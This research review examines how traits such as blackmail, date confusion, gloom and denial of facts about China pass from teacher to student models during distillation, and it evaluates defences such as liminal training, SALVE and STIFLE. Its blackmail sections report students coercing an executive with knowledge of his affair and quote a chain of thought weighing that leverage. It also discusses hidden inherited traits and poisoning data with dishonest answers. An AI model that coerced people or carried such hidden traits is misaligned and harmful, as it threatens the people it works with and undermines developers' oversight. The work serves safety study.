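A low blackmail score can be misleading, because the model may not have noticed that it could blackmail anyone. This was probably true of Olmo, which almost never recognised the opportunity in its chain of thought. But it does not explain the result for the Flash student trained on Olmo's responses, which recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students and was the least likely to use it when it did.

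Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with Olmo's, but it hardly depended on which teacher answered them. Gemini's own SFT data may contain frustrated responses to prompts that don't occur in Olmo's data, or it may not adequately cover how to respond to repeated rejection. The team did not pursue either possibility. It also suspects a difference in pretraining, because Flash scored higher on negative emotion than Olmo even when both had trained on Olmo's data.

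Soligo and colleagues' results are somewhat at odds with that suspicion. They had the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo continue the same half-written replies, and found similar amounts of negative emotion in all three. Later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. But Gemma and Gemini are different models, and continuing a reply is a different test from answering a user who keeps saying no.

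### Deleting examples and rewriting them

The team then focused on date confusion and blackmail, and on how Gemini's responses differed from Olmo's. It first mixed the two models' responses at random. As Gemini's share rose, date confusion rose almost linearly. Blackmail was noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini's responses was enough to produce it.

Next, the team picked out two groups of prompts that might matter more than others. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had a response from Gemini or Olmo that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. The team trained Flash four times for each group, and the outcome was the same for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the role-play prompts.

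| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Present |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Present, almost unchanged |
| Deleted | Olmo's responses | Absent |

The study's central result is the comparison between the second and third rows. In both, the student saw none of Gemini's responses to the selected prompts, but it lost the trait only when it was trained on another teacher's responses instead.

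The team calls each group of prompts both sufficient and necessary for its trait. "Sufficient" is fair, at least when the rest of the data is Olmo's, but "necessary" is misleading because the trait survived when the team deleted the group.

A weighted average gives a rough idea of how this could happen. Suppose a student asked to summarise a document from 2026 draws on all its training examples, but gives more weight to those that resemble the task. Let the date prompts have a total weight of 9 and all the others a total weight of 1, and count Gemini's responses as 1 and Olmo's as 0. With Gemini's responses throughout, the average is

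(9 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (9 + 1) = 1

If Olmo's responses replace Gemini's on the date prompts, it becomes

(9 × 0 + 1 × 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.1

If the date prompts are missing, their weight drops out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which leaves

(1 × 1) / 1 = 1

So deletion changes nothing, because the student then relies on examples that are less like the task but come from the same teacher. The formula also predicts the straight line for random mixtures, since an even mixture gives about 0.5. The weights are invented, and the team did not fit any such formula. The formula describes blackmail less well, because blackmail did not rise in a straight line.

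The researchers describe the same effect, writing that when they remove the examples of a behaviour, adjacent behaviour "leaks in" and fills the gap. They mention also seeing this with negative emotion when they filtered Gemini's own SFT data.

Soligo and colleagues' remedy for negative emotion also supplied better responses instead of only removing bad ones. They paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated responses with calm responses to the same puzzles and trained the model to prefer the calm ones. The share of responses scoring 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3%. The parallel is only loose because this was preference training on a finished model.

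### Eighty-nine prompts that raised blackmail

The team tried three other groups of prompts. The first was 210 prompts that Gemini or Olmo refused. The second was 2,327 prompts where one of the two mentioned that it might be in a simulation. The third was 89 refused prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety-related prompts that makes up part of Olmo's data.

None of these groups affected date confusion more than its size would suggest. Almost all of them affected how often Flash blackmailed, especially when the team added a little of Gemini's data to Olmo's. Flash blackmailed more often when it trained on Gemini's responses to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, and on Olmo's responses to the rest. The researchers suggest that blackmail is more "virulent" than date confusion, meaning that many different parts of Gemini's data can cause it.

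Training on responses to prompts about safety surprisingly encourages blackmail, possibly because the group includes every prompt that either model refused. Olmo's teacher may have refused some harmful requests that Gemini complied with, and training on Gemini's responses to those requests would teach the student to be less cautious. The team does not report how often this happened.

The effect may also be smaller than it looks. The team picked WildGuardMix after another experiment, which swapped each part of Olmo's data in turn, drew attention to it. When a score is noisy and researchers follow up the part of the data that moved it most, they are likely to overestimate the effect.

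The role-play result suggests a more specific explanation for blackmail. The team thinks Gemini often blackmails because it tends to play a role, and that a student that picks up this tendency starts to blackmail too. If so, the student has inherited a readiness to act out whatever the scenario seems to call for, rather than a specific tendency to blackmail. That would be less sinister than a general willingness to coerce people, but the model could still blackmail someone if it were run as an agent with access to real email.

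### Mild examples or a borrowed persona

The researchers started with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails, and their results rule out several of them for date confusion and blackmail. Pretraining alone can't explain these two traits, because the same pretrained model lost them when it trained on other teachers' responses. The prompts alone can't explain them either, since they were identical in every run.

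Either explanation could still account for negative emotion. The team thinks underspecification is possible. If the SFT data has no examples of how to respond to a user who repeatedly rejects the model's answers, the student falls back on behavior it learned in pretraining, and deleting more data doesn't add the missing examples.

The cause of date confusion and blackmail must be in the responses. The simplest explanation is that a filter catches the obvious examples and misses the mild ones. For instance, Gemini might hedge about whether a product exists yet without mentioning a date. A filter that searches for dates would miss that response, and a student trained on many such responses might generalise from mild hedging to open disbelief.

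The other main account is the persona selection model, which holds that a pretrained model can imitate many characters and that fine-tuning in effect selects the one most likely to have written the training data. The team considers two versions. In one, the student learns from the data that it is Gemini and takes on whatever its pretraining text associated with Gemini, including traits that never appear in the SFT data. In the other, it infers from the responses what kind of assistant wrote them, and that kind of assistant also doubts the date. Either version would explain why deletion fails, because the 9,266 Gemini responses left after the team deleted 734 all point to the same character.

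The team counts the smooth rise of date confusion in random mixtures as mild evidence for a persona. But if a single quality of "Gemini-ness" caused all three traits, as in the simplest persona account, they should have risen and fallen together, and they did not.

The rewriting result is also hard to explain with a strong version of the persona account. The student still trained on Gemini's responses to more than 92% of the prompts, which should have been enough to identify the character, yet it stopped doubting the date. It could be that a student can adopt a persona and still learn an exception to it. This is close to the team's own view that date confusion comes mainly from the date prompts but also fits the rest of Gemini's persona well enough to survive without them. The researchers say they can't tell whether the leak comes from a persona or from ordinary generalisation.

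### Why this is probably not subliminal learning

Subliminal learning was also one of the seven hypotheses, but the team counts its results as evidence against that explanation. The classic form of subliminal learning mostly depends on the teacher and student sharing starting weights, yet Gemini 3 Flash picked up the traits from Gemini 3.1 Pro even though the two had different initialisations. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that hidden traits transfer much more weakly between different models than within one model, and *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes transfer between model families as noisier.

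The data also differed, since Gemini's responses were full answers in ordinary language. The researchers add that simple transfer of the teacher's traits would not explain why students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

The argument from initialisation is weaker because the two Gemini models are related. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Flash as based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation, says that Google used distillation to train the models of Flash size and below, storing a shortened list of the teacher's probabilities for each next token. If Google made Gemini 3 Flash in a similar way, the student had learned from a model closely related to its teacher before the experiment began. That alone can't have caused the two traits, because Flash lost them with other teachers.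 But it might have made Flash unusually quick to pick up Gemini's habits.

Later experiments on open models ran a stronger test by using a teacher from an unrelated family. The DeepMind comparison also can't show which difference between the models mattered, because Gemini, Kimi and GLM differ in many ways besides the three traits.

Tang and Yen (2026) dealt with both problems in *Imprinting*. They made two teachers from the same Qwen model by training them on opposite endings to 22 short scenarios. One teacher became more willing to risk harming people to reach a goal, and the other became more careful. Both then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained students from other base models on the correct answers. They then tested the students on business decisions in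 which one option advanced the goal but risked hurting someone.

The table shows how often two of the students avoided the harmful option.

| Student | Careful teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 45.6% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 44.7% | 28.1% |

So a general disposition can pass between different base models through correct answers to ordinary questions. But when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from a Mistral model, the transfer was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed. They also found that replacing the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unaltered teacher's made a student more careful without significantly changing its accuracy, which agrees with the DeepMind team's result on rewriting.

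### How far the result reaches

The DeepMind study is an informal research update that calls its results preliminary, and DeepMind has not released the 800 date prompts. A reader of the post ran a quick test and found date confusion in two Gemma models, but not much more often than in a Qwen model of similar size. The trait may therefore be less peculiar to Google's models than the study's comparison suggests, although the reader tested Gemma rather than Gemini.

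All three scores depend on an AI model's judgement of another model's text. Soligo and colleagues checked their judge against a second one, but that check covered their version of the negative-emotion test, not the two main traits in the DeepMind study. The blackmail scenario is artificial enough that a model may treat it as fiction, and the team thinks Gemini more or less does. A change in the blackmail score can still show something about what passes from teacher to student, but it is a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

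The team did not try replacing responses within Gemini's own SFT data, which has different prompts and presumably many more of them. Google DeepMind still seems to take the work seriously, since *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists it under a programme that aims to get its results into production models.

Rewriting is difficult for a developer. The team knew which traits it was looking for and had another teacher without them, but it still had to guess which prompts mattered. Most people would not have thought to check the link between blackmail and role-play. Nie and colleagues' filter for VulnLLM-R also deleted data, based only on verdicts.

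Gemini 3 Flash is also very different from the specialists that a security team might distil. It is a large general model that outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro on a range of benchmarks, according to its model card, and here it trained on 10,000 prompts about many subjects. A narrow training set of vulnerable code would contain little role-play and few dates, so there would be fewer obvious ways for the student to pick up these traits. But it would also contain nothing to counteract them if the student picked them up from the rest of the teacher's answers.

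## Small open models trained on Gemma and Qwen: which traits a weak student can carry

Google DeepMind traced traits in Gemini that passed between two large, closely related models. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Arthur Conmy (2026) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, pairing each teacher with a student from a different family. Traits still passed from teacher to student, but the two small students never learned to blackmail. It is hard to tell whether they lacked the trait or only the skill to act on it.

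### One recipe for every pair

Conmy drew 20,000 prompts on many subjects from Olmo 3's SFT data. A teacher answered each prompt, and the student trained on the answers with LoRA for one epoch at a high learning rate. He chose teachers and students from different model families to rule out most subliminal learning. For the first pair in the table, the teacher's answers cost about $3 and the training about $30, not including filtering.

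The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Average score of 0.68 out of 10 after filtering |
| Denial of facts sensitive in China | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Rose from about 1% to about 35% after filtering |
| Blackmail | Gemma-4-31B | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | Rose from about 5% to 26% |
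| Blackmail | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0–1% |
| Blackmail | Gemma-4-31B | Llama-3.2-3B | At most 3% |

Conmy left out date confusion because none of the candidate teachers showed it. Gemini 3 Flash did not show it on his 64 test documents either, so the test may have been too weak. He has released 77 sets of weights from the experiments as *Hereditary Weights*, which should make the results easy to check.

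### A slightly gloomy Qwen

To measure negative emotion, Conmy used Soligo and colleagues' test of repeated rejection and had an AI judge score the most negative passage in each reply. Before training the student, he removed every example that a judge scored 1 or more out of 10, about 1,000 of 20,000. The student still averaged 0.68 on the test.

That score is low compared with Gemma-3-27B's own average, which Soligo and colleagues found rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Most of the student's negative replies scored between 1 and 4. A few were more negative, such as "My mind is going around the drain", but overall the student inherited a weak version of the trait.

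Because a base model may express some frustration whatever it trains on, Conmy also trained the same Qwen model on answers from Llama-3.1-70B as a control. That student scored lower, so the choice of teacher made a difference here, whereas in the Gemini experiments it hardly affected negative emotion. Gemma's students still scored higher than Llama's when he divided the scores by the length of the replies, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

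A stricter filter barely lowered the student's average, from 0.68 to 0.63, and the ranges across training runs overlapped. For this filter, Conmy ran the judge several times and removed every example that any run had flagged, which raised the number removed from 1,011 to 1,988. Of the 977 extra examples, 93% had never scored above 2. If the student learned from mild gloom in the remaining answers, that gloom is too mild for this judge to detect.

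The student might instead have taken on a Gemma persona after learning from the answers that it was Gemma. To test this, Conmy removed every answer containing words such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind" and retrained the student. It no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as gloomy. This is good evidence that the gloom didn't come from a persona that depends on the name, but the student could still have inferred a Gemma persona from the style of the answers.

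### A Llama that denies what happened at Tiananmen

Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses this censorship to test honesty. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept 100 of the questions it answered least accurately, using 90 of them for the final test.

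They then collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model verify them. An AI judge scores each response by marking whether it mentions, omits or contradicts each relevant fact. Contradictions count as denials, but refusals and omissions do not. The researchers chose questions that Qwen answers badly, so the scores are a poor measure of how often a model makes false statements in ordinary use.

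Conmy's teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied facts about 44% of the time. The Qwen base model already showed a good deal of censorship, so he chose Llama-3.2-3B as the student. An AI classifier searched the training data for anything sensitive in China and flagged only four of the 20,000 rollouts. After training on the remaining rollouts, the student denied about 35% of the documented facts, compared with about 1% before.

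The 1% starting figure makes the student look slightly better than it was, because Llama-3.2-3B is a base model with no training in answering questions, and a rambling reply that never addresses a fact can't contradict it. Some of the increase may therefore come from the student learning to answer questions and then making the usual mistakes of a small model. *Denial* is also a safer word than *lie* for this student. Casademunt and colleagues showed that Qwen3 knew many of the facts, because it sometimes stated them correctly, but nobody has shown this for the small Llama.

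A further experiment suggests that ordinary mistakes are not the main cause of the student's denials. Conmy added 660 new prompts about China to the original 20,000, making up about 3% of the data. When Qwen answered them, the student's denial rate rose to 48%, roughly the teacher's own rate. When Gemma-3-27B answered them honestly, the rate fell to about 5%, even though the student was the same size. The honest answers may have taught the student some of the facts it was tested on, though, so the comparison doesn't separate knowing those facts from being willing to state them.

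For a developer, this remedy is more practical than searching the original data for the cause. It requires an honest teacher and some idea of which subject to cover. But someone with other aims could add 660 dishonest answers just as easily.

Conmy doesn't know what in the data causes the student's denials. The classifier looked for content about China, but he notes that follow-up work by Helena Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente suggests more general political content may be responsible. For example, Qwen might write about protest or religion in other countries in a way that favours governments, and a student could extend that to China. If so, the student would have learned a political outlook from text that expresses it, which is much easier to explain than learning it from unrelated text. Hu and colleagues cite Draganov and colleagues (2026) as also finding transfer between different models,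 though Conmy questions whether the filters in that work caught all the related content.

### A finance specialist that did not inherit censorship

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, got the opposite result from a more specialised student. It used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the teacher's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student's was that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

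*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, by the company's founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes a test using 152 pairs of prompts written by CTGT. Each pair has one question about China and a similar one about somewhere else, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This separates censorship of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores differed by 45 points between the Chinese and the matching questions. Every student's gap stayed within one point of what it was before distillation.

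Several differences could explain why Llama picked up denials and GPT-OSS did not. CTGT's data covered only finance, and there was much less of it. Conmy used 20,000 answers, while CTGT used 181 written solutions and 176 on-policy examples, according to a passage from the company's write-up quoted in the discussion under Gorlla's post. GPT-OSS was also a finished assistant with settled ways of answering political questions, whereas Llama-3.2-3B was a base model with none.

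The amount of training data probably affects how strongly a student picks up a teacher's traits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, a teacher with an "evil" system prompt wrote only numbers for the student to train on. AI judges rated 10.7% of the student's answers unsafe after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. The paper reports that transfer between model families also became clearer with more data. A developer who checks a student trained on a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that appears in the full run.

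Casademunt and colleagues mention a case between Conmy's result and CTGT's. They considered including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but dropped it because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1 did. They suspect this was because the Llama model wasn't censored before distillation.

CTGT's student is closer to a domain specialist than any of Conmy's, so its result is more reassuring for someone distilling a model to read code or balance sheets. Semafor points out that the result covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT also has a commercial interest in distillation, although it says the models it sells don't use Chinese ones.

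### Blackmail in a larger student

To test for blackmail, Conmy used a version of Anthropic's scenario in which the model is told to serve American interests and the company's plans conflict with that goal. Gemma-4-31B, the teacher, blackmailed the executive in nearly every run. The largest student was Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, which has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion per token.

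Nemotron blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs (5%) before training and in 116 of 450 (26%) afterwards. The three training runs gave rates between 21% and 31%, so the increase is well beyond chance. The increase appeared almost entirely when the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans. The student sometimes considered blackmail even when it decided against it. In one chain of thought it wrote, "I could potentially use the affair information as leverage", before doubting whether that was ethical.

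Role-play mattered again. An AI judge identified 844 prompts that seemed to involve it. Deleting them left the blackmail rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with those of Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, cut the rate to 8.7%, removing about four-fifths of the increase. Conmy thus found the same difference between deleting and rewriting as the DeepMind team, in a student from a different company and model family.

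### Why the three-billion-parameter model scored near zero

The Llama student's low blackmail score is not a sign of good conduct. The training service Conmy used did not support a chain of thought or an email tool for this model, so he had to represent both as ordinary text. In the first version of the test, the student continued the inbox, writing up to 80 emails as the people in the scenario and none as Alex, the AI it was supposed to be. A judge flagged one response as blackmail, but there the student was writing as the executive, threatening his mistress.

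The second version allowed one email, in a fixed format, and told the model not to impersonate anyone. This stopped the impersonation, but 28 of 60 responses broke down into gibberish or stray formatting. One of the 30 runs with a conflict of goals counted as blackmail. In that run, the student proposed using the affair to force a delay, but its reply trailed off before it sent anything.

The untrained Llama produced no gibberish in 60 responses, so size alone doesn't explain the trained student's gibberish, though the untrained model engaged less with the scenario. The trained student wrote about three times as much reasoning. It had learned to imitate a long chain of thought and could keep this up on prompts like those in its training data, but not in an unfamiliar scenario full of emails. Li and colleagues' smallest Qwen students had similar trouble with long reasoning in mathematics.

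### Why the nine-billion-parameter model is harder to explain

Qwen3.5-9B-Base blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, with 90 runs in each condition, and the same explanation doesn't apply. Conmy considered whether Nemotron did better because its earlier training as an assistant had taught it to reason and use tools, but found little support for this, since both students used the email tool inconsistently and both engaged with the scenario.

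In one transcript, the Qwen student labelled the emails about the affair as personal and ignored them, then sent a single email warning about the strategic implications of the company's plans. Nemotron, however, identified the affair as possible leverage even in runs where it did not use it. Perhaps the smaller model missed the opportunity, but one transcript can't rule out that it recognized the leverage and had no inclination to use it.

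The two students differ in other ways too. Nemotron occasionally blackmailed before distillation, so Gemma's answers may have strengthened an existing tendency. Nobody has run a fairer comparison, which would use several sizes of one model family, all with the same earlier training.

### What weakness might hide

These results suggest that a student's weakness may hide traits that need planning while leaving visible those that need only an answer, though no experiment has tested this directly. A model can deny a fact by writing one false sentence, but to blackmail someone it has to notice a secret in one email, connect it with a threat in another, and write and send a message that uses it.

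An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two students are equally willing, and each would blackmail in 40% of the runs where it managed all three steps. A strong student that manages each step 90% of the time would blackmail in

0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29

or 29% of runs. A weak one that manages each step 30% of the time would do so in

0.4 × 0.3³ = 0.01

or 1% of runs. For a trait that takes only one such step, the rates would be 36% and 12%. The weak student would look harmless on the blackmail test and clearly not on the other, although its willingness was the same throughout.

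The best support for this inference is that each small student failed to blackmail but picked up another trait. The Qwen model became gloomier, and the Llama model denied facts. The data can't be the whole reason they failed to blackmail, because Gemma-4's answers to the same set of prompts made Nemotron blackmail more often. The comparison is loose, though, because the traits came from different teachers, and Conmy switched the chain of thought on for blackmail and off for the other two traits.

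Tang and Yen's test of business decisions provides some evidence, because it measures something closer to blackmail but only requires the student to make a choice. Students with 7 or 8 billion parameters still picked up their teacher's willingness to put people at risk. The same happened with on-policy distillation, where a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful option 28.4% of the time with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the careful one. So a student of roughly the size that never blackmailed can inherit a willingness to accept harm to other people. However, these students had already been trained as assistants, and their teachers had been trained specifically to differ in this respect.

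A model can also carry a trait without showing it, for reasons other than weakness. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers passed a trait down a chain of students and found settings in which a student no longer showed it. When they steered the original model with the shift that training had produced in the student, the trait appeared in those settings, so the student had kept the trait but did not express it there.

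If weakness does hide some traits, a developer could expose them with something like a relearning test. The developer would train the small student to use email and other tools, with data from a teacher that doesn't blackmail, and then run the scenario again. The student's blackmail rate should stay near zero if it never inherited the trait, but might rise with its competence if it did. The same could happen if a customer later trains a small specialist with the hidden trait to work as an agent.

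A specialist that only gives verdicts needs less planning ability, but it can still inherit harmful traits that don't require planning. For example, a model that reads code and reports whether it is safe can do harm with a single false answer.

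## Attempts to block or detect inherited traits: three studies from autumn 2026

Many defences against subliminal learning work only for a trait the developer already has in mind. For example, the defence in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* measures the direction in which a particular trait would move the student, then limits movement in that direction during training. It cut the rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy. But a developer who suspects malice can also test for it directly, and traits that nobody has thought of are harder to defend against.

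Three studies from September and October 2026 address that case. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, try to stop traits from passing to the student during training. Hu and colleagues examine a dataset before training and try to describe in words what a model would learn from it. Egan and colleagues look for a trait in the weights of several students of the same teacher. None of the three methods requires the teacher's weights or a student known to be clean.

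| Method | What the user needs | Test across model families |
|---|---|---|
| Liminal training (Yanagisawa and colleagues) | The training data and the student's starting weights | One, with a trait plainly visible in the data |
| SALVE (Hu and colleagues) | The training data and the student's starting weights | Yes, on selected preference data, but not on a teacher's own text |
| STIFLE (Egan and colleagues) | Several varied datasets from one teacher, the student's starting weights, and a student trained on each dataset | None |

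### Holding the student back at the start

Liminal training is SFT with a penalty for moving away from the student's original predictions. At each token the loss is

−ln q(teacher's token) + λ KL(q₀‖q)

where q is the student's current set of probabilities and q₀ is the set it gave before training. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero.

In the earlier example about a function that copies its input, the teacher gave "length", "size" and "type" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the untrained student gave them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With λ at 1, the average loss is lowest halfway between the two, at 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. With λ at zero, it is lowest at the teacher's own probabilities. (The researchers also flatten the probabilities in the penalty with a temperature of 2, which this example leaves out.)

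They tested the method on five models. In the main experiments, the teacher was a copy of the student given a prompt about loving an animal. It wrote either number lists or solutions to GSM8K problems. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, under ordinary training and then under liminal training. The first two results columns cover the probability that the student starts its answer with the teacher's animal.

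| Student | Animal, number lists | Animal, GSM8K solutions | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.2, +0.1 | +1.1, 0.0 | +28.7, +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +3.4, +0.1 | +1.0, −0.1 | +14.9, +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.1, +0.1 | +0.3, −0.1 | +12.5, +13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.8, +0.3 | +0.9, +0.3 | +34.8, +27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +2.2, +0.5 | +13.3, +4.1 | +23.9, +25.4 |

Many of these averages are small because rises and falls partly cancel out. After ordinary training on number lists, the smallest Qwen student became 6.9 points more likely to name the dragon and 8.0 points less likely to name the cat. The cases with strong transfer are more informative. Ordinary training raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's probability of naming the eagle by 51.2 points, while liminal training raised it by 0.1.

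Liminal training failed most clearly on Gemma, which gave the wolf a probability of 3% before training, 57% after ordinary training on a wolf-loving teacher's solutions, and still 23% after liminal training. Llama's task performance fell the most, by 7.3 points of GSM8K accuracy.

In the one test across model families, GPT-4.1 nano solved GSM8K problems in French. The researchers trained the smallest Qwen model on these solutions, then asked it questions in English. The share of French replies below is averaged over the whole training run.

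| Training | Replies in French | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |

This result suggests that a developer can keep much of a teacher's skill without its manner, and that the penalty should be applied early. It is not an example of subliminal learning, because the solutions are openly in French.

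The lasting effect of an early penalty is puzzling. Once λ reaches zero, the loss rewards copying the teacher completely, so one would expect the trait to appear late rather than stay absent. Yanagisawa and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. The penalty may only delay the trait, since the main runs lasted just three passes and the peacock preference that Blank and colleagues studied needed more than two passes to appear. Developers also cannot assume that every penalty on change will work, because Feng and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights made transfer stronger.

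The researchers also tried to pass on misalignment but could not do so reliably, so the method is untested on the traits that matter most for safety. They did not measure side effects on calibration or instruction-following.

### Why paraphrasing is not a dependable cure

A simpler idea is to have a model reword the training data, in the hope of removing any traits the original wording carried. But the student then learns from the rewording model's word choices, so that model becomes a teacher too.

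In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or hinted at the animal, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. When the paraphraser was prompted to love dolphins, the student named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral paraphraser did. The increase for eagles was 11.1 points. The effects were small for two of the other three animals, and the researchers could not distinguish any effect for the third, the owl, from chance.

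The meaning of the sentences seemed to make little difference. When the model that favored dolphins faithfully paraphrased sentences that attacked them, its student still named the dolphin 18.1 points more often.

A paraphraser that lacks the trait and comes from a model family unrelated to the student's should do better against signals that depend on shared weights, but Gisler and colleagues did not test one. Even such a paraphraser would preserve any trait carried by the meaning of the text, such as a political outlook. Yanagisawa and colleagues also found paraphrasing unreliable, but they reworded only the prompts, not the teacher's answers, so their results are little evidence about rewriting answers.

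### Turning a dataset into a prompt

SALVE looks for the system prompt that best predicts a dataset. According to Hu and colleagues' proof, this should be the teacher's own prompt. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the researchers begin with a "soft prompt", 128 lists of numbers that take the place of the words in a system prompt. They adjust these numbers, but not the model's weights, until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.

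They then ask the model to repeat its system prompt. It can often put the soft prompt into words, but it may also give a generic answer such as "You are a helpful assistant". To make this more reliable, they build the text one sentence at a time. In each round, the model writes 16 continuations of each of four candidate texts. The researchers try each extended text as the system prompt and keep the four that best help the model predict a sample of 256 training examples.

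Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls generated lists of numbers, and 18 of 20 runs on those lists produced a prompt naming the right animal. One such prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The model's loss on the data was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the teacher's real prompt. Seven standard prompt-search methods never produced a prompt naming the animal. Taking the best of many verbal descriptions also succeeded 18 times, so the soft prompt seems to matter more than the sentence-by-sentence search.

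A run of SALVE takes about an hour and a half on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. SALVE doesn't alter the student, so it doesn't reduce task performance, but it can only warn the developer. The warning appears to come at the right point, because when the researchers diluted the biased lists with unbiased ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration of biased lists at which students began to prefer it.

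The method did much worse when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a prompt. The recovered prompt named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In 36 others, the search produced a prompt that named the animal, but another prompt predicted the data better. A more thorough search would not fix those cases, because a short text is a poor description of what steering does to a model. One prompt recovered from a teacher steered toward wolves contains a request for ancient poetry, followed by "howling" repeated over and over.

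To test SALVE across models, Hu and colleagues used existing preference data that a small OLMo model had selected to encourage sycophancy or malice. They ran SALVE three times on each of five student models, four of which differed from the model that selected the data. An AI auditor then read each recovered prompt and guessed what the training would do. For almost every student, the auditor guessed the trait from at least one run. It almost never did so with prompts recovered from randomly chosen data.

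Single runs were unreliable, however. On the sycophancy data, one of Qwen2.5-7B's three prompts revealed the trait in nine out of ten audits, while the other two never did. One of those two called for sarcasm and cat pictures, which could have led a developer to look for the wrong problem.

A domain dataset may pose a harder problem. Hu and colleagues warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effects. The prompt that best predicts ten thousand security reports is presumably a request for security reports, and mentioning a slight tendency to deceive might improve the prediction too little for the prompt to include it.

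### What several students have in common

STIFLE avoids the problem of a dominant subject by using many subjects. One teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and the user trains a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. Any trait the teacher has should change every copy in much the same way, while the skills each task requires should change them by different amounts.

Suppose three datasets change a model along two directions, one for a trait and one for a skill.

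| Direction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.67 | 1.5 |

The average change is four times as large along the skill as along the trait, so averaging alone would mostly recover the skill. Dividing by the variance reverses this, making the trait component about 33 times as large as the skill component. In general, the estimate of the trait's direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1, where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S is the covariance matrix of those changes across datasets. When the trait and the skill vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ is the same as the division in the table.

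Egan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error, which is the share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait. They define a direction's inconsistency as its variance divided by the square of its mean. The error is at most the square of the trait's inconsistency divided by the skill's. Here those values are 0.02 and 0.167, so the limit is 1.4%. The proof assumes that the trait is more consistent than any shared skill, that the tasks do not depend on the trait, and that the datasets are varied enough for their peculiarities to cancel out.

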